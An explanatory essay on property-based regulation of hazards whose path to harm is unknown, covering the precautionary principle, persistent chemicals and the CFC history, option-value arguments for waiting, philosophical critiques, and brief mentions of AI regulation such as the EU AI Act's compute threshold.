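# Regulating hazards whose path to harm is not yet known

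## What does it mean to regulate a hazard before its path to harm is known?

Some safety rules apply to a thing because of one of its properties, before anyone can explain how it would hurt people or the environment. Governments have written such rules for chemicals that do not break down, for materials made of very small particles, and for experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily. In the 2020s, regulators and AI companies began to do something similar for AI models that can pursue tasks without human direction (autonomy), or that could help build better AI models, which then help build the next ones (recursive self-improvement).

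Supporters see these rules as a way to act while people can still avoid the damage, but critics think they burden useful things on a hunch. The dispute is partly about evidence, but a fair amount of it is about words, because people use "risk" and "precaution" to mean several different things.

### Hazard, risk and the path between them

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. A risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Bleach in a locked cupboard is a hazard that carries very little risk. A risk source is a factor, such as a substance, an experiment or a capability of an AI model, that might give rise to a risk, alone or with other factors. The causal pathway is the chain of steps from the risk source to the harm.

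The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), which studies the health effects of polluted sites, traces how contaminants reach people by looking for five elements: a source of contamination, a way for the contaminant to travel, a point where people meet it, a route into the body, and a population that could be exposed. ATSDR's *Exposure Pathway Categories* gives a worked example of a solvent depot that opened in 1983, had several large spills straight away, and had a leaking underground tank until 1986. Three nearby residents drank from private wells. They first tested the water in 2015, found elevated levels of the solvent trichloroethylene, and switched to the public supply in 2020.

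From 2015 to 2020 all five elements were present, so ATSDR classes the pathway as completed. Before 1983 there was no source, so assessors can eliminate the pathway for that period. For the 32 years in between, the pathway is only "potential" because the solvent was in the ground but nobody knows when it reached the wells. A completed pathway does not establish injury, which depends on how toxic the solvent is, how much of it people drank and for how long, and needs its own evidence.

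This case is easy in one respect, because everyone knew that solvents leak, groundwater moves and people drink from wells, so only a measurement was missing. A path to harm that nobody has thought of is much harder to deal with.

### Three kinds of rule

Lawmakers can impose a duty at different points between a hazard and the harm it might cause. A property-based trigger applies when a thing has a stated property, without requiring proof of how it causes harm. A pathway-based rule applies only when someone has shown or modelled a specific route to harm. A harm-based rule applies once someone has been hurt.

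Suppose a company invents a water-repellent coating for raincoats. Its molecules hardly break down in soil or water. Nobody has tested it on animals, and nobody has suggested how it could make anyone ill.

With a property-based trigger, a laboratory measures how long the molecule lasts. If it lasts too long, the company must test it for toxicity, keep it out of wastewater, or at least notify a regulator before selling any coats. With a pathway-based rule, the company can start selling, and its duties begin when a scientist shows, for example, that the coating comes off in the wash, survives sewage treatment, builds up in fish, and reaches people who eat the fish in a dose that damages the liver. With a harm-based rule, the company has no duties until people fall ill and somebody links the illness to the coating.

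*Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network, describes a meeting where 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists complained that this last task is hard. They also objected to pathway-based practice because risk assessment gives new products the benefit of the doubt. The drawback of imposing the duty earlier, based on a coating's properties, is that it will also apply to coatings that would never have hurt anyone.

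The choice of rule also settles who has to do the science. For drugs, pesticides and food additives, many countries require approval before sale, and the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes the effect: the law treats the product as hazardous until the business does the work to show otherwise. Where no approval procedure exists, it may fall to consumers or public authorities to demonstrate the danger. (Prior approval is a close relative of the property-based trigger, though a pesticide needs approval because of what it is for, and killing things is what it is for.)

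The ministers of the countries around the North Sea made an early commitment to regulate substances by their properties, in two declarations that the European Commission reprinted. In 1987 they accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear" evidence of a causal link. In 1990 they went further and promised to act on substances that are "persistent, toxic and liable to bioaccumulate" (build up in living things), even with no evidence to prove a link between emissions and effects. The word "toxic" implies that the ministers knew something about what these substances could do to an organism, but they were willing to act without knowing how discharges led to the damage.

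### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A pathway may be called "unknown" because one measurement is missing or because the whole pathway is unknown. A distinction from economics helps to sort these cases. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses earn profits at all. A merchant who knows every possible outcome of a venture, and the probability of each, can spread the losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost. Knight called this measurable condition "risk" and used "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can measure. His "risk" is a state of knowledge, whereas risk as defined above is a quantity that only people in that state can calculate.

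In *Keep it complex*, Andy Stirling (2010) adds two conditions. Ambiguity arises when experts disagree about the question itself, such as whether to ask "is this safe?" or "is this worse than what we have now?". Ignorance arises when some possible outcomes are unknown, so no one can assign them a probability. Stirling, who has sat on British science advisory committees, thinks advisers are under pressure to present all of these as measurable risk. He cites 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, many of which reported tiny margins of error or none. Their results differed by many orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

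The best illustrations of the three states come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies on hazards that governments were slow to control. Before 1974, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were a case of ignorance because their path to harm was wholly unknown. They were inert under normal conditions and less dangerous than the chemicals they replaced. Nobody had considered what they might do in the stratosphere, so they would have passed even a very careful risk assessment.

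In 1974 scientists proposed a mechanism, then untested, by which CFCs could destroy ozone. Ozone loss was now a recognized possibility, but there was no sound basis for giving it a probability, which makes this a case of uncertainty. Ignorance also remained, because CFCs might cause harm by other routes that nobody had imagined.

Antibiotics in animal feed are a case where the path to harm is known in outline but its probability is not. Widespread use breeds resistant bacteria, and the resistance can pass to people. A British expert committee foresaw much of this in the 1960s. In 2001 the European Environment Agency still classed the problem as one of uncertainty, meaning that the impacts were known but their probabilities were not. Its case studies attribute this partly to decades in which nobody did the relevant research.

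Regulators usually face ignorance when no part of the path to harm is known, and uncertainty when someone has at least outlined it. The exception is when enough people have already been injured that statisticians can measure the probability of harm without understanding the mechanism, as they did with smoking and lung cancer. This isn't possible for a new substance, because it has no record of injuries.

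Not everyone thinks the line between risk and uncertainty matters. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, the philosopher Dominic Roser argues that policymakers almost always have some subjective probability, and should use even a shaky estimate if it is the best available. This seems sensible when a pathway to harm has been conjectured, because an expert can at least be asked for an estimate. It is less helpful under ignorance. One can assign a probability to "some harm we have not thought of", but it is hard to say what evidence would change that probability or how severe to assume the harm would be.

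The European Environment Agency also distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. "Institutional ignorance" means that somebody in society has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not, which a duty to disclose data can remedy. "Societal ignorance" means that nobody has the information, and the remedies are research and the use of technologies that society can later change or abandon.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

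The precautionary principle is the usual legal and moral basis for regulating a hazard before its path to harm is known. It is a family of principles that allow or require protective action before the science of a harm is settled, and they vary considerably in strength.

The mildest of the well-known versions of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Governments may still decline to act for other reasons, such as cost, and the principle does not cover damage that is both minor and reversible.

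The Wingspread Statement of 1998, signed by the Science and Environmental Health Network and others, is stronger in almost every respect. It says that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The harm need not be serious, and the statement does not mention cost-effectiveness. The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The process must also be open and democratic and must examine alternatives, including doing nothing.

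The European Commission wrote its Communication of 2000, the most detailed of the three, partly to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. The Commission regards the decision to act as political and separates it from the choice of measure, which has to meet conditions. No one may invoke the principle until scientists have identified potentially negative effects, evaluated the evidence as fully as they can, and found the risk too uncertain to determine. Even then, the right response may be to fund research, inform the public, or do nothing.

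If officials do act, the European Commission expects the following of their measures:

- They are proportionate to the level of protection that society has chosen, and do not aim at zero risk. A ban is sometimes the only possible response, but officials should look first at milder options such as reduced exposure or provisional limits.
- They do not discriminate: officials treat comparable situations alike unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
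- They are consistent with measures in equivalent areas where the data are complete. A poorly understood chemical should meet rules of similar scope to those for a well-understood one.
- They rest on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, in the short and long term. This includes non-economic considerations, and health weighs more than money.
- They are open to review. A measure lasts as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society, so its life depends on the progress of science and not on a date in the calendar.
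- They can assign someone the duty to produce the missing evidence. This may be the producer or importer, but the Commission wanted that decided case by case and refused to make it a general rule.

The Commission said explicitly that missing proof of cause and effect does not justify inaction, so a conjectured pathway can be enough to act on. A wholly unknown one probably is not, because the Commission starts from a potentially negative effect that somebody has identified. Regulators would also find it difficult to compare costs and benefits, because they could not specify the benefit of acting. A year later, the European Environment Agency instead reserved the word "precaution" for the state of ignorance, and gave as its first example the use of persistence and bioaccumulation as "predictors" of potential harm. The raincoat coating, which is long-lived and has no suspected effect, is therefore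 a central case for precaution under the Agency's definition, but a doubtful one under the Commission's approach.

The legal standing of the precautionary principle is unsettled, as is its content. The European Commission declared in 2000 that the principle had become a general principle of international law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden agree in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and argue that it obliges states to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI, but they concede that lawyers still debate its exact scope.

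### The parts of a property-based trigger

A workable property-based trigger has five parts, whatever principle justifies it: a property, a way to measure it, a threshold at which the trigger applies, the duty that follows, and an exemption for things that turn out not to need that duty. For the coating, the property is persistence, which a laboratory measures as the time half of the substance takes to degrade in water. The threshold might be sixty days, and the duty might be to test for toxicity before sale. The coating might be exempt if results show that it does not build up in animals or harm them.

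A trigger can fail in any one of these parts even if the others are sound. Measurement is a common weak point because the property that matters is often hard to observe, so regulators measure a proxy for it instead. For example, EU lawmakers were worried about the most capable general-purpose AI models, and in the AI Act they chose the amount of computation used in training as the proxy. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk.

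The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. In 2025, the independent experts who led its drafting warned that this threshold was becoming outdated. They had written the chapter for perhaps 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that within a few years hundreds of models would exceed the threshold, many of them well behind the frontier. The experts proposed to update the threshold, to give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and to explore thresholds that take account of capability as well as computation. They did not propose changing the underlying concern with the most capable models.

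The same chapter brings the older vocabulary of precaution into AI regulation. Its glossary defines a "systemic risk source" as any factor that could lead to a systemic risk, alone or with others, and the examples include a model's capacity to improve itself. A provider can list such a factor without a proven pathway to harm, but must then look for one through "systemic risk modelling", which the European Commission defines as a structured attempt to specify the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Companies that sign the code also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where the lack or quality of data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". The practical consequence is modest. When companies identify risks, they should consider where current trends in AI research and adoption are heading, as well as what today's models can do.

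## Why might a property alone be enough reason to act?

A regulator who wants to restrict a raincoat coating that nobody suspects of harm has to justify the restriction. The usual justification is that some properties determine the scale of a harm but not its kind. A molecule that takes decades to break down can stay in the soil that long, whether it turns out to damage livers, thin eggshells or do something no one has thought of. If it travels in air or water, it will reach people who never owned the coat. If no one can collect it again, any damage will continue after people stop using it. A regulator can learn all of this from measurements of how the molecule breaks down and moves, without knowing what the damage would be.

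A regulator cannot tell from these measurements whether there will be any damage. Defenders of property-based triggers give different reasons for acting anyway.

### Pandora's box

In *World in Transition* (1998), the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a scientific panel that advises the German government, tried to sort global risks into classes before deciding how to manage each. Two German social scientists, Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, published the best-known account of the scheme in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002). They thought probability and extent of damage were not enough to evaluate a risk, so they also asked how uncertain the estimates were, how far the damage would spread, how long it would last, whether it was reversible, how long it would take to appear, who would bear it and how much public conflict it would cause. This gave them six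 classes, named after figures in Greek myth and legend.

| Class | What is distinctive about it | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Enormous possible damage, very low probability | Nuclear power plants | Reduce the size of the possible disaster |
| Cyclops | Large possible damage, unknown probability | Earthquakes | Find out the probability and prepare |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both unknown | Some uses of genetic engineering | Precaution and research |
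| Pandora | Harm only presumed, but wide, lasting and irreversible | Persistent organic pollutants | Precaution, containment and substitutes |
| Cassandra | Large and likely damage, long delayed | Gradual climate change | Build a sense of long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Low risk according to experts, strong public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Public discussion and trustworthy information |

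In the myth, Pandora's evils did no harm while they were in the box, but once they were out, nobody could put them back. Persistent organic pollutants, long-lived carbon-based chemicals such as the insecticide DDT, fit this description. When such a chemical is new, scientists may only suspect that it causes harm, but they know that it will spread and persist. Klinke and Renn use these known properties in place of the severity of the harm, which nobody can estimate.

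Nobody can estimate the probability or the damage of risks in the Pythia class either, but there is no particular reason to expect a mistake with them to be worldwide and permanent. Ignorance alone therefore does not put a risk in Pandora's class. It would be too broad a test, because there is some ignorance about almost everything new, and WBGU concedes that the world cannot guard against every global risk.

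### Persistence and spread

Martin Scheringer, an environmental chemist at ETH Zurich, has worked on the chemical version of this argument for three decades. In the 1990s he proposed measuring the threat from a chemical by its persistence and its spatial range (roughly, the size of the region in which most of the exposure occurs). A chemist can calculate both without toxicology, from how fast the substance breaks down and how it moves between air, water and soil. Part of the reasoning is ethical, because a substance with a long range reaches people who did not benefit from its use. Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026), in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*, still think regulators pay too little attention to this injustice.

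Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) take the argument furthest in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* They want regulators to act on a chemical's high persistence alone, even without evidence that it is toxic or builds up in organisms, and call this the "P-sufficient" approach. They give a half-life of six months or more in at least one part of the environment as an example of high persistence, but do not propose it as a legal limit. When they wrote, EU law gave persistence special weight only in combination with other hazardous properties.

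They illustrate the argument with a simple model of the world, consisting of the lower atmosphere, the surface ocean and the top ten centimetres of soil. Into this they released invented chemicals at the same constant rate of 100 moles an hour. Some had a half-life of 2 days and others a half-life of 2,000 days. A chemical stops building up when it disappears as fast as it arrives, and if degradation is the only way for it to disappear, the amount present at that point is:

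amount = emission rate × half-life ÷ ln 2

For the short-lived chemicals this comes to about 6,900 moles, which they reached in 20 days. The long-lived ones took between 33 and 48.5 years to level off, at roughly 4 million moles. (The formula would give 6.9 million, but a good part of these chemicals drifts into the deep ocean, the deep soil and the stratosphere, which the model leaves out.)

In another run, emissions rose for ten years and then fell for ten. The amount of the short-lived chemical rose and fell with them. The long-lived one kept accumulating for more than four years after emissions peaked, and much of it remained for many years after emissions stopped.

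The claims about build-up and slow recovery are hard to dispute because they are close to arithmetic. They also limit the argument, because build-up depends as much on the emission rate as on the half-life, and a persistent chemical that a laboratory makes by the gram will never reach a large amount. To get from build-up to harm, Cousins and colleagues argue that the number of possible effects is infinite, so no testing programme can rule them all out, and that a rising concentration makes some effect, known or unknown, more likely. Once people discover the effect, they can clean up a few heavily polluted sites at great expense, but not the oceans.

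Critics object that sand, water and nitrogen are persistent too. *The PFAS Conundrum* similarly classes persistence as a physico-chemical claim, not a toxicological one. Scheringer and Cousins (2026), in *Is Persistence a Hazard?*, reply that they are talking about organic chemicals other than polymers. They argue that nearly all of these are toxic at some dose, because cells take them up, and that persistence raises the dose. This is a decent answer, but it means the case for action no longer rests on persistence alone. It also depends on some general knowledge of what organic molecules do inside cells, and Scheringer and Cousins accept that their concern is not with persistence as such. Anyone who wants to use the argument outside chemistry needs equivalent background knowledge.

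A better argument for acting on a property alone is that early estimates of toxicity can prove badly wrong. In 2002 West Virginia's drinking water guideline allowed 150 micrograms per litre of PFOA, one of the PFAS, a family of very long-lived fluorine compounds. The US Environmental Protection Agency later set a limit of 4 nanograms per litre, which is 37,500 times lower. The first was a state guideline and the second a national rule, so a change of policy may explain some of the drop, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of it.

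Cousins and colleagues also appeal to the historical record. They argue that so many of the known highly persistent chemicals have done serious damage that restricting the others would be prevention and not just precaution. The record is bad, but many of these chemicals are well known because they did serious damage. To estimate the chance that the next one will be harmful, we would need to know how many highly persistent chemicals there are, including the ones that have caused no trouble. Cousins and colleagues themselves call for more degradation tests to help find this out.

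### When does an undiscovered effect become a global threat?

Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, asked what has to be true for an effect that nobody knows about to become a global problem. They were responding to a proposal from 2009 for a set of "planetary boundaries", limits within which humanity can operate safely. One of these covered chemical pollution, but nobody had defined it. Persson and colleagues thought there were probably many such boundaries, and that pollution threatens to cross one when three conditions hold at once:

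- It disrupts a vital process of the Earth system, and nobody knows that it does.
- Nobody discovers the disruption until its effects are global, or are bound to become so.
- The effects are hard to reverse, because no one can readily lower the level of pollution.

A very poisonous chemical that breaks down in a week will not usually meet these conditions. It does its damage near the source, where someone may notice, and its level falls when people stop releasing it.

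The list is awkward to use for screening because a chemist can check in advance whether a substance will spread around the world and how long it will stay there, but not whether it has an effect nobody knows about. MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014) faced this problem in *Identifying chemicals that are planetary boundary threats*, when they turned the conditions into profiles for sorting commercial chemicals. Sorting against some of the profiles looked feasible, but they found the unknown effect the most challenging part. They recommend ranking chemicals by likely environmental exposure, and separately monitoring the Earth's vital processes for unpredicted disruptions.

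Arp, Gredelj and colleagues (2024), in *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)*, apply the conditions to TFA, an extremely persistent substance that forms when some modern refrigerants break down. They consider the unknown-effect condition met, partly because concentrations could exceed existing safety thresholds for water and soil, and partly because TFA may already be having unnoticed effects. Neither reason shows that the condition is met, because the thresholds concern known effects and any substance could have unnoticed ones. The case for restricting TFA may well be good, but it rests on persistence, accumulation and ordinary evidence of toxicity, and the claim about unknown effects adds little to it.

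### Chlorofluorocarbons, from the 1920s to the Montreal Protocol

CFCs meet all three conditions, as Scheringer and colleagues point out, and are a good test of whether acting on persistence would have helped.

Chemists developed the first CFCs in the 1920s, and manufacturers sold them as replacements for toxic or flammable refrigerants such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide. By the 1960s, the industry was worth $8 billion in the United States alone, according to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. Between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, a new instrument, the electron capture detector, allowed scientists to find traces of CFCs in the open air.

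In 1972 the biochemist Peter Goldman, who studied how enzymes break the bonds between carbon and elements such as fluorine, warned that compounds with a carbon–fluorine bond posed "at least a potential threat to the environment". He based this warning on a property of the compounds, the stability of that bond, and on their growing use, but could not offer a mechanism for harm. A year later James Lovelock, who had invented the detector used to measure CFCs in the atmosphere, concluded that they were "no conceivable hazard". He could rule out only the hazards that people were then able to conceive of.

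In June 1974, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs damage the ozone layer by rising intact into the stratosphere and releasing chlorine there. This pathway depends on the stability of CFCs, because a less stable gas would mostly break down before it got that high. In 1975, Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Within about a year, researchers had linked chemicals that had seemed harmless for decades to two separate global effects.

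The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased out CFCs as propellants in spray cans, but growth in other uses offset the reduction. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It took effect in 1989 and has since ended almost 99% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances.

Willi and colleagues modelled what would have happened if the world had started to replace CFCs in 1975, straight after the warnings. Levels of ozone-depleting gases would have returned to their 1980 values about 20 years sooner. The Antarctic hole would still have formed, but it would have closed about 25 years sooner. The two main CFCs last for 52 and 102 years in the atmosphere, and by the time anyone had thought of the pathway, some version of the hole was already unavoidable. The scenario is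 a feasible phase-out that leaves several other ozone-depleting chemicals alone, so an abrupt worldwide stop might have done better.

Regulators who waited until the pathway to harm was known were therefore bound to be late, and they could have started decades earlier by acting on persistence. But a complete ban on CFCs in the 1930s would have left households with the toxic and flammable refrigerants that CFCs replaced. Cousins and colleagues propose a milder response, phasing out the non-essential uses of a persistent chemical first and limiting emissions from the essential ones. Cosmetic and convenience sprays still accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, so this approach could have removed over half of the market without affecting refrigeration.

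A six-month threshold would also have covered the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less damaging substitutes that made the eventual phase-out easier. The most common HCFC lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere. A single cut-off treats it the same as a gas that lasts 100 years, although the difference matters a good deal when the practical choice is between the two.

### The value of waiting

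Economists have a different argument for holding back something whose effects are uncertain, and it does not depend on a bad track record or a dislike of risk. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Preserving the area keeps the choice open, because development cannot be undone. If better information is on its way, keeping the choice open has a value that people miss when they simply compare the expected costs and benefits of acting today. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

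Suppose a product yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case releasing it at any time causes an irreversible loss of 150. Releasing it now has an expected value of 20 − (0.1 × 150) = 5, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would favour release.

Now suppose the company holds the product back for one period, during which a study shows whether it is harmful. If it is harmful, the company abandons it and gains nothing. If it is harmless, the company sells it in the remaining period and gains 10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and is the better choice, even though it gives up half the possible benefits.

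Whether the company should wait depends on the chance of harm, *p*. Releasing now is worth 20 − 150*p* and waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*), so waiting is worth more when *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%. Releasing now has a positive value as long as *p* is below about 13%. Between 7% and 13%, the product would pass the ordinary test, but the company should still wait.

Other assumptions give different answers:

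| Situation, with a 10% chance of harm | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A study will reveal the truth | 5 | 9 |
| The study has an even chance of revealing the truth | 5 | 4.5 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 5 | 0 |
| A study will reveal the truth, but the harm stops when sales stop | 11.5 | 9 |

If the company learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same 10% chance a period later, with only one period of benefits left. Release would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the company would not release the product, and waiting would be worth 0. Waiting is therefore better than releasing now only if the study has more than a 5/9 chance, or about 56%, of settling the question.

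In the last row, a harmful product does 75 of damage in each period it is on the market. The damage is obvious by the end of the first period, so the company stops selling. Releasing now is worth (0.9 × 20) + 0.1 × (10 − 75) = 11.5. With these numbers, the case for delay needs both irreversibility and learning.

"Waiting" here means keeping the product off the market, not leaving it on sale while the regulator gathers better evidence. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) worry about this second kind of waiting in the case of AI. By the time people properly understand what AI systems can do and how they affect the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively, so early action on poor information can be worth more than later action on good information. They compare this to closing borders at the start of a pandemic. They also point to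 connectivity, a property that works rather like spatial range. An AI system with many connections to other systems can pass its failures on to them, whereas one in a closed environment is likely to be less dangerous.

### When the pathway resists study

Persistence makes a loss hard to reverse, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will learn more about the hazard during a delay. If governments had held CFCs back for ten years in 1930, the gases would still have passed every test that anyone thought to run. People would have waited ten more years for safer refrigerators and learned nothing about ozone from the delay.

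By 1974 scientists had a specific hypothesis to test, and a pause in the least essential uses would have limited the damage while they tested it. Waiting is usually most valuable when someone has already proposed a pathway to harm, and least valuable under complete ignorance, which is the condition the European Environment Agency thought precaution was for.

If no study is likely to reveal the pathway, a regulator can still judge the product on its expected loss. In the example, this would justify a ban only if the chance of harm were above 13%, whereas 7% is enough to justify waiting for a good study. The ban would also have to be permanent, or nearly so, because no study is expected to provide a reason to lift it. For a persistent chemical, the regulator would have to estimate the chance of harm mostly from the record of similar substances, even though the harmless ones are hard to count.

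Making the loss reversible may be more productive. Scheringer and Cousins want chemists to design molecules that break down harmlessly after use, although they admit that manufacturers often want durability.

A small trial can also help if it shows whether the product is harmful. Suppose a tenth of the product brings a tenth of the benefit, does a tenth of the damage and is enough to settle the question. Releasing that much in the first period is worth 1 − 1.5 + 9 = 8.5, almost as much as waiting for a perfect study. This works only if the harm is visible on a small scale. With CFCs, a few thousand refrigerators would have leaked far too little gas for anyone to notice a change in the ozone layer.

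## Does acting without a known pathway forbid too much?

If governments had banned CFCs in 1930, people would have kept buying refrigerators that could poison them or catch fire. Critics of the precautionary principle think such trade-offs are usual. Keeping a product off the market also has effects, some harmful and some unforeseen, and a regulator who considers only the product's effects will miss them.

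### Dangers on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this objection its best-known form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He thinks no reasonable person could object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration. He objects to a strong version, which requires regulators to step in as soon as something might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Strict regulation, mild regulation and no regulation all carry some possible risk, so a regulator who applied this rule consistently would have to reject all three.

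Sunstein gives many examples of precautions that create risks of their own. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good ones from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. In 2001 US officials debated whether to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close some local water companies and that their customers would turn to private wells with even more arsenic.

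Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to guide decisions only because the people who invoke it leave out some of the risks. In his account, they notice dangers that are new, vivid or man-made, and overlook the dangers of going without whatever they want to restrict.

The legal scholar Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that even the strong version does not require anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. It mainly shifts the burden of proof, so that companies must research the dangers of their products before people get hurt. A duty to test the raincoat coating, for example, delays the coat but does not paralyse anyone.

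Regulators can also weigh the dangers of acting against the dangers of not acting. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, gives the example of nitrites, which manufacturers use to cure bacon. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 US officials kept nitrites legal, lowered the amount, and required manufacturers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar substance that blocks the carcinogens from forming. Residual nitrite in cured meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

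Those officials could make the comparison because they knew both pathways. A regulator with a property-based trigger may know neither. The regulator can still apply the trigger because it depends on a single property, but this is the narrow view that Sunstein criticizes. If the alternative to the coating breaks down in weeks, the regulator has at least one reason to prefer its unknown dangers, since they will mostly end when people stop using it. If the alternative is acutely poisonous, a persistence trigger doesn't help, and someone has to compare a known danger with an unknown one.

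### Any possibility has an opposite

The philosopher Neil Manson found a related problem in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He split the principle into three parts: a type of damage, a standard of evidence that the damage might happen, and a remedy. He considered a version that calls for the remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. This version has the same weakness as Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The wager's weakness is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing on those grounds.

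Suppose somebody claims that fragments of the raincoat coating could set off a chain of events that wipes out ocean plankton. The manufacturer answers that a ban could bankrupt it just before its laboratory discovers an antibiotic that would stop a terrible epidemic. Neither side has any evidence. If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out a choice, the regulator must both ban the coating and allow it.

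Defenders of precaution therefore need a way to tell which possibilities deserve weight. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed one in *Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996). Building a bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might not building it, and neither story deserves to be taken more seriously. Releasing a new species of earthworm is different, because much more could go wrong if people release it than if they don't. Hansson looks for features that make the uncertainty lopsided in this way: novelty, effects with no clear limit in space or time, and interference with a complex system that is in balance.

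Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) begins with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying it everywhere would mean never crossing a road. Gardiner borrows three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers should use maximin only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the outcomes they consider must be realistic.

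In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel turns the paralysis objection into a test: a version of the principle cannot justify a measure that it would also forbid. If the mere possibility of harm is enough to rule out the coating, it is also enough to rule out the ban, so the regulator must demand stronger evidence of harm until the ban is no longer ruled out. Steel calls this requirement consistency. Together with efficiency, which means choosing the least costly of the measures that pass, it makes up his test of proportionality.

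Sunstein later proposed his own principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He argued that when an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, regulators may have good reason to eliminate the worst case, as long as doing so is not too expensive and does not create comparable dangers elsewhere.

These tests give different results for three possible complaints about the coating:

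| | "It might wipe out ocean plankton" | "It might damage the liver, as similar molecules do" | "It lasts for decades, but nobody suspects any effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansson | Ignore it, because the antibiotic story is just as good | Give it weight | Give it weight, because the coating is new and may spread without limit |
| Gardiner | Exclude it as unrealistic | Act, if the damage would be unacceptable and people can easily do without the coating | Unclear, because nobody can describe the unacceptable outcome |
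| Steel | Exclude it, because evidence this weak would also forbid the ban | Act, if the ban passes the same test | Act only if long life counts as sufficient evidence |
| Sunstein (2007) | Exclude it as extremely improbable | Compare costs and benefits in the ordinary way, unless the harm would be catastrophic | Usually the same, because nobody has described a catastrophe |

All of them rule out the plankton case, but they rely heavily on words like "realistic". Hopster (2021) explains in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that any plausible version of the principle needs a threshold for when a possibility is real enough to act on, and critics doubt that anyone can state one properly. One version that Steel discusses requires a scientifically plausible mechanism, a standard that CFCs would not have met until 1974.

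Hansson gives the clearest support for a rule that applies when nobody suspects any particular effect. But his approach could cover far too much, since almost any new technology is novel and affects something complex. The main limit on it is the question of whether effects would be confined in space and time, which for a chemical means roughly how far it spreads and how long it persists.

### Is the principle incoherent?

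Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that the principle conflicts with other things a rational person should accept. He proved two theorems to support this. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) proves stronger versions that need fewer assumptions.

The first concerns a rule that rejects whichever option is more likely to cause a catastrophe and, if two options are equally likely to cause one, rules out neither. Suppose two coatings each have a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 90% chance of working very well and a 9% chance of working badly, and for the second these figures are reversed. The rule leaves both coatings acceptable, although the first is plainly better. The rule is easy to repair by letting ordinary benefits break the tie.

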